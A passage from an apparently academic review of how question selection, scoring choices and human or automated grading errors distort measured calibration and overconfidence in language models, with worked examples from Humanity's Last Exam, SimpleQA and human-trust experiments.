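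The review of general-knowledge quizzes doesn't show that selection explains all overconfidence. Five points of overconfidence remained on randomly drawn questions. By Juslin and colleagues' estimate of response error, the ends of the confidence scale would produce 2 or 3 of those points. Brenner and colleagues also pointed out that other researchers had found overconfidence in predictions for which nobody selects the questions, such as doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. The review can't settle those cases because it covers only quizzes.

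Brenner and colleagues also objected that nobody knows what population a "representative" question should come from. All pairs of large German cities form a clear population, but few people need to compare them. For language models, the natural choice might be the questions that users ask, but these vary between products and change over time.

### Why a rational judge can fail a calibration test

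In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) argues that even a perfectly rational person can be miscalibrated on a given test. Psychologists observe a person's confidence and the share of answers that are right, but not how confident a rational person would have been with the same evidence. They would need to know that too before concluding that the person is irrational.

Dorst describes how a tester can make any rational person look overconfident. The tester starts with a set of claims that the person is rationally 80% confident in, 80% of which are true, then removes the true ones and tests the person on the rest. The person doesn't know about the removal, so they still report 80% confidence in each claim, even though all of them are false. Because the tester chose the claims this way, the result is not evidence about the person's reasoning.

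Dorst shows that calibration tests still provide evidence about rationality under two conditions, which he calls Deference and Independence. Deference means that if the tester learned that the rational confidence in a group of answers was 80%, the tester would also be 80% confident in each of them. Independence means that learning whether some of the answers are right wouldn't change this confidence in the others. Randomly drawn, unrelated questions roughly satisfy both conditions. In his example, a tester who starts out 37.5% sure that a person is substantially overconfident should become 78% sure after learning that only 70% of the person's 50 answers at 80% confidence are right.

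Deference fails when the tester knows something about the questions that the person doesn't. Dorst suggests that a tester who knows that only half of all the answers on the test are right might expect answers given with 80% confidence to be right only 70% of the time, even if the person is rational. A result of 70% would then count in favour of rationality. But a low overall score can be a sign of overconfidence, in which case the usual conclusion may still hold. Dorst therefore recommends calculating how far a rational person would depart from calibration on the particular test, and comparing real people with that prediction instead of with the diagonal.

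Answers are not independent when they tend to be right or wrong together. His example is an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, from which someone draws one coin and tosses it 100 times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but either all the tosses or none will come up heads, so a rational person will look badly miscalibrated. Benchmark questions that share a passage or a premise can have a milder form of this problem.

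Users of a language model may care less about whether it is "rational" than about whether they can trust its confidence estimates. Dorst's argument is relevant to them too, because a large gap between confidence and accuracy on a test of selected questions doesn't imply a large gap on the questions they ask.

### Benchmarks filtered against existing models

Some benchmark developers follow a procedure close to Dorst's recipe. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors recruited by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Before human reviewers saw a question, the submission system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still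 go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

Removing the questions a model answers correctly creates overconfidence only to the extent that the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose a calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 draft questions and gets 800 right. The developers discard those 800 and keep the 200 it got wrong. If the model repeats its mistakes, its accuracy on the finished test is zero and its overconfidence score is 80 points, although the model has not changed. If every attempt were instead a fresh draw with an 80% chance of success, the model would get about 160 of the 200 right and show no overconfidence.

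The effect on another calibrated model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the filtering model. If the other model also states 80% confidence and its mistakes are independent of the filtering model's, it will get 80% of the remaining questions right. If it states 80% but shares half of the filtering model's mistakes, it will get 50% right and look overconfident by 30 points.

Phan and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap across bins and gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The table uses the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt.

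| Model | Part of the filter | Share correct | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 87 |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% | 84 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% | 80 |

The calibration error averages 85.5 for the four models used in the filter and 81 for the four outside it. This small difference roughly matches the second group's higher accuracy, which averages 7.9% compared with 4.8%. Grok 2 had the largest error, though none of the filtering models came from the same company. Models of that generation evidently failed on many of the same questions, so being outside the filter did little to reduce a model's calibration error.

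The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of selection from real overconfidence. A better test would be to set aside a random sample of draft questions before running any model on them, then compare each model's gap on that sample with its gap on the questions that passed the filter.

Phan and colleagues argue that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty. This is fair, because many of the questions are visibly difficult, and a model with good judgment should be less sure of an answer about a hummingbird's tendons than of one about a capital city. But it would still not know that the developers had removed the hard questions that models got right, and the instructions given to the models, which specify only the format of the reply, don't mention this. Wrong answer keys also add to the gap, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) measures calibration error before and after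 correcting them.

A low calibration error on a filtered test doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model can get one by stating the same low confidence for every answer. If GPT-4o, which got 2.7% of the full set right, had stated 5% every time, its calibration error would have been about 2 instead of 89. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, so the measure can't show how often a model makes things up.

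### Newer models on Humanity's Last Exam

Newer models have much smaller calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* than the models used to filter its questions, all of which had errors of at least 83 in the original results. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam got 25.3% right, with a calibration error of 50. By November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had reached 54.8%, with an error of 39.

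Higher accuracy alone can produce much of this improvement in calibration. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 4.6% of the full set right and had a calibration error of 88. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right and had an error of 51. If a model had stated 95% confidence in every answer, the same rise in accuracy would have cut its error from 90 to 49. The newer Gemini may be no better at recognising hard questions and may just get fewer of them wrong.

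But accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in calibration error between models. The second and third models on the November leaderboard have nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. An RMS error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so the second model's mean confidence was at most about 67%. The filter can't account for a 31-point difference between two equally accurate models on the same questions. The second model's confidence must be lower on these questions, or better matched to which answers are correct. To find out whether it is better calibrated in general or just more cautious everywhere, researchers would need to test both models on unfiltered questions.

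These errors now affect safety rankings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests, including one for miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that learns more facts but keeps stating the same high confidence would look safer on this test.

Questions are still being selected for difficulty. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety updated HLE-Rolling, a revised version of the exam, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means that current models get a question right, the update removes questions those models answer correctly, so their measured overconfidence will rise even if their confidence stays the same.

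### SimpleQA's weaker filter

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The question writers checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. This is a much weaker filter than one that requires every model to fail. If four calibrated models each had an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes were independent, each would be right on 66% of the questions that passed. A model that stated 80% confidence would look overconfident by 14 points, compared with 80 points under the stricter filter.

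To check the filter, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o, and they concluded that the questions were hard for leading models generally. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, so Claude may have skipped questions it would have got wrong.

Wei and colleagues found that the OpenAI models whose calibration they describe consistently stated too much confidence. They show this in a plot but don't give an ECE. They also asked each question 100 times and used the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. By this measure, o1-preview was close to calibrated on the same filtered questions, so it could have given a better estimate than its stated confidence on this test. On an unfiltered test, though, the same shares might look underconfident.

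In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing topics and reconciling sources. They wanted to make it more reliable and more challenging. These aims can have opposite effects on measured calibration, because correcting wrong answer keys tends to raise accuracy, while choosing harder questions lowers it.

### Scoring only the highest-rated answer

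Selection can also happen within a single question. Michael and colleagues asked each model for the probability that each option in a multiple-choice question was correct. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, then took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its stated confidence. If the probabilities contain random error, the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low.

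If a question has two options that are equally likely to be right, a model with no response error would rate both at 0.50. A model with response error might instead rate one at 0.50 + *e* and the other at 0.50 − *e*, where *e* is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model chooses the option it rates higher, and that rating is 0.50 plus the absolute value of *e*, which averages 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08. Stated confidence therefore averages 0.58, but the chosen option is right only half the time.

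If the two ratings have independent errors of the same size and the researcher rescales them, the average is about 0.556 instead, because the errors partly cancel. The effect grows with the number of options. With five equally likely options and independent errors, the winning rating averages about 0.32, while the chance of being right is 0.20.

Response error with a mean of zero can't change the overconfidence score when it has no influence on which answer the researcher scores. Here, the same error affects which answer is scored and raises that answer's rating, so it can change the overconfidence score.

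The effect disappears when one option is clearly better. Let *d* be the distance between the better option's true probability and 0.5, and let the underlying judgments be calibrated. With mirrored errors of standard deviation σ, the overconfidence score is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The table applies this with σ = 0.1.

| True probability of the better option | Mean stated confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
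|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| 60% | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

In the second row, most of the gap comes from lower accuracy, because the error sometimes makes the model choose the worse option.

This mechanism probably explains little of the nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found. The effect is close to zero at high confidence, which most answers had, and replies vary little at temperature 0, which all but one of the models used. It also cannot explain GPT-4o's 50-point gap on the five-option logic puzzles, where an error standard deviation of 0.1 would add at most about 12 points. Mistakes that recur each time a model evaluates an option can have the same effect, but they are part of its underlying judgment.

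Several formats avoid the upward push from response error:

- The researcher fixes the answer first and asks for its probability in a separate call, as Meyer and colleagues did in one of their conditions. The new error then had no part in choosing the answer.
- The researcher asks for two independent sets of ratings, uses one to choose the answer and takes the confidence from the other.
- The researcher scores the ratings of all the options, including the losing ones. The errors that push the winner up then cancel against those that push the others down, though the calibration curve can still be too flat.
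- The model rates an answer that someone else supplied.

Michael and colleagues used the last format for HaluEval, a set of questions with ready-made answers. The models were still overconfident, so scoring the highest rating can't be the only cause of overconfidence in their study. But about half of the supplied answers were deliberately false, which is another way of selecting material that may mislead.

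Taking the most frequent of many answers, as Wei and colleagues did, also slightly overstates how often the model gives that answer. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more frequent one makes up about 54% of 100 replies on average, and about 62% of ten replies.

### Replies that researchers leave out

Researchers also select data when they discard replies. Dropping answers because of their stated confidence doesn't change the accuracy at the confidence levels that remain. If a model declines every question on which it would have stated less than 50%, its answers at 80% are right as often as before. The calibration curve shifts only if, at a given confidence, the dropped answers are right more or less often than those kept. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, because its filter removed the questions that models got right.

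Michael and colleagues dropped replies that they couldn't parse, replies that gave every option a probability of zero, and 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe". The hedged replies probably reflected low confidence, so dropping them makes the models look slightly more confident than they were. But 54 replies could hardly have changed the average, since about 69,000 remained.

Another rule had a much larger effect. It kept only the questions that all eleven models had answered in a usable form, so that the models could be compared on the same questions. This cut the total from 7,514 to about 6,300, and the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If each model independently failed to give a usable answer about 9% of the time, that would be enough to remove that many puzzles.

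If models fail to answer more often on puzzles that require long reasoning, the remaining 86 puzzles are easier than the full set, and the study understates overconfidence on the full set. If the failures are unrelated to difficulty, they reduce precision but don't cause bias. GPT-4o got about 31 of the 86 right. Its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 13% to 76%, depending on how it would have done on the 144 missing puzzles. Reporting each model's results on every puzzle it answered, alongside the results on the shared set, would narrow this range considerably.

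Wei and colleagues instead graded SimpleQA replies as "not attempted" when they neither gave nor contradicted the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku was right on 5.1% of all questions but on 20.6% of those it attempted. Comparing its confidence on attempted questions with its accuracy on all questions would overstate its overconfidence by about 15 percentage points.

Phan and colleagues kept replies with no stated confidence, but told the model that graded the answers to record the missing number as 100%. If 5% of replies lacked a number and the rest averaged 70%, this rule would raise mean confidence by 1.5 points. If a model honestly replied only that it didn't know, the reply would contain neither an answer nor a confidence, so the grader would record it as a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

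## How errors by human and automated graders distort calibration

Random grading mistakes can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A grader who misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones rejects four of the 80 and accepts one of the other 20, so the model scores 77%. The score falls because there are more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept.

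### What wrong marks do to the curve

Let *a* be the true share of right answers in a bin, *u* the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and *v* the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. On average, the share marked right is

$$g=a(1-u)+(1-a)v=v+(1-u-v)\,a.$$

If a grader marks 5% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, a calibrated model's answers at 0.95 confidence have a measured accuracy of 0.905, so the model looks overconfident by 4.5 points. At 0.20 confidence, measured accuracy is 0.23, and the model looks underconfident by 3 points. The slope of the calibration curve falls from 1 to 0.90.

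Response error also flattens the curve, but it rotates the curve around the average judgment, so the overconfidence score doesn't change. Grading error rotates the curve around *v*/(*u* + *v*), which is 0.5 here, regardless of the questions. A model that mostly states more than 50% therefore looks overconfident overall. If the two kinds of error are independent, their effects on the slope multiply. With the reliability ratio of 0.69 from the earlier example, the slope would be 0.62.

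If graders marked 5% of correct answers as incorrect and 5% of incorrect answers as correct, a calibrated model with a mean confidence of 88% would appear overconfident by 3.8 points. Both error rates would have to be about 12% to produce the whole nine-point gap that Michael and colleagues found.

Real graders seldom reject right answers and accept wrong ones at the same rate. Matching an answer's text to a key mostly errs by rejecting right answers in unexpected wording, as it did in the trivia experiment of Meyer and colleagues. Language models used as judges often accept too many wrong answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark one another's answers to multiple-choice questions with known keys. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report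 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar judge as its example. The table applies the formula to these graders and to an invented text matcher.

| Grader | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Score when 95% are right | Score when 20% are right | Curve crosses the diagonal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 23% | 0.50 |
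| Strict text matching | 10% | 0% | 85.5% | 18% | 0 |
| Example from Lee and colleagues | 10% | 30% | 87% | 42% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro | 16% | 40% | 82% | 49% | 0.72 |

A lenient judge can hide a lot of overconfidence in a weak model. The least accurate model on MMMU-Pro got 27% right by the answer key. A judge with GPT-5.5's error rates would mark 52% of its answers right, making the model look 25 points less overconfident than it is.

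Grading errors also counteract the hard-easy effect. With any grader in the table except the strict matcher, a calibrated model would look underconfident on a hard enough test and overconfident on an easy one, the reverse of the usual finding. Even strict matching would produce more overconfidence on the easy test than on the hard one. Grading errors could create a hard-easy effect only if graders made more mistakes on hard tests, for instance because hard questions have worse answer keys.

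### Correcting for known error rates

If the two error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* recovers the true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{g-v}{1-u-v}.$$

For the two bins in the first example, the correction gives (0.905 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.95 and (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges, and Choi and colleagues give a version for separate ranges of confidence, which a corrected calibration curve needs.

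The correction magnifies chance error because it divides by 1 − *u* − *v*. In the earlier example of 500 questions in ten bins, chance alone gave a calibrated model an ECE of 4.5 points. Correcting for 5% errors each way would raise that to 5.3 points, and correcting for a judge like GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro would raise it to about 11. A bin's corrected accuracy can also exceed 1. If a grader with 5% errors each way happens to mark every answer in a small bin as correct, the formula gives 1.06.

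Researchers also have to estimate the error rates, usually by having people mark some of the same answers. If the judge marks *N* answers, and people check the judge on *n*<sub>1</sub> right answers and *n*<sub>0</sub> wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-u-v)^2}\left[\frac{g(1-g)}{N}+\frac{a^2\,u(1-u)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-a)^2\,v(1-v)}{n_0}\right].$$

Suppose 80% of answers are right, the judge's error rate is 5% on both right and wrong answers, and people check 100 answers of each kind. The last two terms give a standard error of 2 percentage points, however many answers the judge marks. All the bins share this error, so it shifts or tilts the whole curve. Lee and colleagues reduce it by starting with about ten checked answers of each kind, then spending the rest of the budget on the kind that adds more uncertainty.

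A judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be of little use for estimating a model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 marked GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, with 84% accuracy. But GPT-5.5 got 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 81% accurate. Choi and colleagues calculate that estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would take four times as many human marks as having people mark a random sample. Using a judge reduced the number of human marks needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro.

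Marking a sample directly worked well in their simulations. With 200 answers, drawn in proportion to the number at each confidence level, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points. A calibration curve would need more marked answers, because a proportional sample contains few answers from the less common confidence levels.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same at every confidence level. Automated judges may well violate this assumption. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists known biases, such as judges favouring longer answers and their own output. A judge may be more likely to accept an answer that sounds confident, even when it is wrong.

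Suppose a judge accepts every right answer, 30% of the wrong answers that a model gives with 95% confidence, and 4% of the wrong answers that it gives with 55% confidence. The judge accepts 14.4% of all the wrong answers in the table below, and a researcher uses this single figure for the correction.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Truly right | Marked right | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
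| 95% | 500 | 70% | 79% | 75.5% |
| 55% | 500 | 55% | 56.8% | 49.5% |

The corrected overall accuracy is exactly right, at 62.5%, so a researcher who checked only that figure would not notice that the accuracy in both bins is off by 5.5 points. The model's overconfidence at 95% appears to be 19.5 points instead of 25, and its perfectly calibrated answers at 55% look overconfident.

One solution is to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each range of confidence, which requires more human-graded answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates one pair of error rates from a small human-graded sample and uses them in a significance test that controls the rate of false alarms.

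Another solution, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's score without using the two error rates. The researcher takes the judge's score for all the answers and subtracts the average difference between the judge's marks and people's marks on a small random sample. In the 95% bin above, the judge's score is 9 points too high, so the corrected score is 79 − 9 = 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

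Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human-marked sample differs from the test data, while the older Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's error rates carry over. This matters especially for calibration curves, because bins differ in accuracy by design. If a judge mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, its score is 4.5 points too low in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 3 points too high in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.20, so subtracting one average difference from every bin would be wrong. If the judge's error rates are constant across bins, researchers can pool the human marks and use the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the error rates vary with confidence, each bin needs its own human marks, and prediction-powered inference makes better use of them.

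Researchers who grade answers automatically usually don't check the grades against human ones. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Researchers graded answers automatically in 61 of them, and checked those grades against human ones in only 14 of the 61.

Ilia and Aziz then tested how incorrect marks affect comparisons between confidence measures. They ranked seven measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did this with human marks and again with various automated ones. For Qwen 7B's answers to a trivia test, the best measure had an average rank of 1.5 with good judges but about 6 with mediocre and bad ones. Across their experiments, incorrect marks tended to worsen the best measures' results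 most.

Grading errors that are unrelated to confidence shrink AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a fixed proportion. When 80% of answers are right and graders make 5% errors each way, a measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74, while one at 0.60 falls only to 0.58. Such errors preserve the order of the measures but bias their AUROC values, although *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes AUROC as unbiased in this situation.

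The ranking of confidence measures changes systematically only when grading errors are related to confidence. The same paper used human marks for 450 answers to trace part of the problem to answer length. The total probability of an answer falls with every added word, and a marking rule that counts words shared with a short reference answer can reject long answers that are right. These answers then have low confidence and are wrongly marked as incorrect, which makes the confidence measure look better than it is. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can even pick a marking rule that favours a particular measure. Its reference standard is an average over several versions of an automated judge, which reduces random variation between versions but keeps any bias they share.

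With enough labelled data, weak judges can still help. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined many judges' votes on which of two responses was better and fitted the result to known answers. Using all the judges usually gave better probabilities than keeping only the most accurate ones. On one benchmark with 174 judges, keeping only the top five roughly doubled the prediction loss. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the fitted weights reverse its votes. Labels are needed to identify which votes to reverse.

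### When the human marks are wrong

Most corrections treat human marks as the truth. Suppose that people and an automated judge each mislabel 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, independently of each other, and that 80 of 100 answers are right. People mark 23 answers wrong, including four that are right. The judge accepts nearly all of those four and about one of the other 19, so measured against the human marks it seems to accept 21% of wrong answers, although the true rate is 5%.

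Correcting the judge's score with these apparent error rates gives an overall accuracy of 77%, the share of answers that people would mark right, when the true accuracy is 80%. The error can be much larger in single bins. A bin with a true accuracy of 95% is still estimated at 95%, but one with a true accuracy of 20% is estimated at 3%. The correction would make a calibrated model look overconfident by 17 points in the second bin.

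Choi and colleagues show how to remove this error if the human graders' error rates are known, for instance from a set of answers whose correctness experts have settled. Their method assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the human graders' mistakes, both among right answers and among wrong ones. If both tend to accept the same fluent wrong answers, the judge's error rates will look too low and the correction will be too small. If nobody knows how reliable the human graders are, a single human mark per answer isn't enough to determine the true accuracy.

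The limited evidence suggests that 5% is a realistic error rate for short factual answers. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 on ordinary trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. If about half the answers were right and the two people made independent mistakes at equal rates, these values would imply error rates of about 3% and 7%. Mistakes that both people made would not appear in these figures.

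Graders can disagree far more when they judge quality than when they check facts. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 automated judging setups with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The automated judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, although most predicted better than chance which of two responses a worker would prefer. A model that gave each response a 61% chance of being acceptable would be right on average by the workers' standard, but it would look overconfident by 58 percentage points under the strictest judge and underconfident by 37 under the most lenient.

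Only one worker rated each response, so the ratings surely contain random error. But as Lyu and Thompson explain, error that averages zero weakens correlations without shifting the average rating, so it would not explain why all 33 setups had different averages from the workers. Such error can change the share of acceptable responses, because it can push ratings across the threshold. One judge's average was within 0.12 points of the workers' on a nine-point scale, yet it accepted 17 percentage points more responses.

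### People's confidence in a model's answers

Researchers can measure the calibration of people who check a model's answers, just as they measure the model's. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each person saw 40 questions but not the model's confidence, which the researchers read from token probabilities.

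In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models', and they overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROC for both the participants and the models.

| Model answering | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
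| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Random error in people's ratings lowers their AUROC, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If ratings are normally distributed, noise would have to make up almost 90% of the variance in ratings of right answers, and the same share for wrong answers, to reduce an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.59. People evidently learned little from the ordinary explanations about which answers to doubt.

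The choice of questions probably also contributed. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the model's confidence was spread roughly evenly across its range. Because low confidence was rare on the multiple-choice questions, this selection favoured questions the model was likely to get wrong. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly. Selecting questions by the model's confidence doesn't change the model's own calibration curve, and neither does dropping low-confidence replies. But people didn't know about the selection, so anyone who expected the model to be as accurate as usual would have looked overconfident. The even spread also tends to raise the model's AUROC, because it includes more cases at the extremes.

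Neither problem affects the main comparison in the second experiment. Another 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. Each question appeared about equally often in each version. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Yet their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone.

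Random error that averages zero cannot raise average confidence in one version and not in another. Grouping cannot explain the difference either, because the groups depend on the explanation, not on anyone's rating or on whether the answer was right. The length of the explanation therefore changed people's confidence itself. The experiment did not test whether length also makes graders more likely to mark wrong answers right. If it does, human grades violate the assumption of constant error rates, as automated grades do.

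Steyvers and colleagues also simulated explanations that matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. People's calibration and AUROC both improved. The smaller sample can't account for the improvement in calibration, because using fewer ratings tends to raise ECE by chance.

### An experiment with randomly assigned groups

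Sun, Li and colleagues (whose five-model comparison appears earlier) also tested how a model's answer affects people's confidence in their own. People answered ten yes-or-no questions and stated their confidence in each answer, then could revise both. Before revising, one randomly assigned group saw the answer from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 or Llama 3.1, and another saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. A control group saw neither. Each group gave about 3,800 to 4,000 answers.

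| Group | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | +0.7 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | +5.0 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | +8.5 points |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more. Also seeing the model's confidence made people much more confident still but barely improved their accuracy.

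Noise explains very little of this. Response errors that average zero can't raise one group's mean confidence by 16 points, and the 100% limit on confidence can only lower the mean. Luck with particular questions largely cancels out, because an answer that someone keeps gets the same mark before and after. Errors in the answer keys would slightly shrink the measured gain in accuracy. If 5% of correct answers were marked wrong and 5% of wrong answers were marked correct, correcting those errors would reduce the third group's extra overconfidence relative to the control group from 7.8 points to about 7.0.

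The increase is therefore real, but it does not necessarily mean that people reasoned badly. The models usually stated confidence above 90%, and a person with no reason to doubt those numbers might reasonably rely on them.

The evidence that people were overconfident at the start is weaker. Sun, Li and colleagues excluded 203 of the 1,364 participants because of their stated confidence, apparently those who had stated less than 50% on about half of the questions or more. The rule is reasonable, because someone who thinks their answer to a yes-or-no question is less than 50% likely to be right should have chosen the other answer. But excluding people with low confidence raises average confidence. With everyone included, initial confidence was 64.0% and accuracy was 62.6%, a gap of 1.4 points. Without the 203, the gap was 4.4 points. The rule used answers people gave before they saw the models'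 output, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between groups.

The researchers also divided the answers by people's initial confidence. Seeing the model's answer and confidence increased overconfidence, relative to the control group, by 14 points where initial confidence was low and by about 2 points where it was high. Low initial reports are partly low by chance and would tend to rise on a second report, but this would also happen in the control group, so comparing the groups removes the effect. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of the 100% limit. Someone who already states 95% has little room to move up, which may partly explain the smaller increase among the confident people, whom Sun, Li and colleagues call "immovable".

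When the model had 90% confidence or less in an answer, the answer was right only about half the time. People who saw these answers became slightly less accurate, if anything, while their overconfidence rose by 13 points, or by 16 when they also saw the model's confidence. The comparison is not quite exact, because the researchers sorted the control group's questions by the average confidence of three models instead of one, but such a small mismatch is unlikely to produce an effect of this size.

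### Trivia players and models

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) compared the calibration of people and models in a trivia game whose clues get easier as a moderator reads them aloud. A team "buzzes" to interrupt when it is confident enough to answer. Seventeen human teams and three models played 93 live matches, 55 between people and a model and 38 between two human teams. The models tended to buzz with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. Sung and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right.

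Grouping answers by whether they were right makes any uncertain judge look overconfident on the wrong ones and underconfident on the right ones, even if it is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 70 points on its wrong answers and underconfident by 30 points on its right ones.

In a separate test, most people were more likely than the models to buzz when their answer was right and less likely to buzz when it was wrong. A different threshold for buzzing would have raised both rates or lowered both, so most people were better than the models at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the test had only 15 players, who answered 35 to 40 questions each. They decided whether to buzz but didn't state a probability, so their data can't be used to draw a calibration curve.

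The questions also put the models at a disadvantage. The question writers tried to keep the clues clear for people, but they could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. Their instructions told them to keep its guess wrong until near the end and encouraged clues that led it to confident wrong guesses. Later models that share some of GPT-3.5's mistakes would look overconfident for this reason alone.

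The calibration score in *GRACE* also rewards overconfidence in any model that is right more than half the time. The score adds the model's confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, and a higher average counts as better calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.28 if it always states 70% confidence, but 0.40 if it always states 100%.

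## How noisy language models' probability judgments are

Response error must be large to explain much of a model's miscalibration. Asking the model the same question repeatedly shows how much its stated probability varies, but this misses the errors that are the same every time.

### What repetition reveals and what it misses

Suppose a researcher asks question *i* in wording *j* for the *k*-th time. The stated confidence is then

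$$s_{ijk}=q_i+b+c_i+w_{ij}+e_{ijk}.$$

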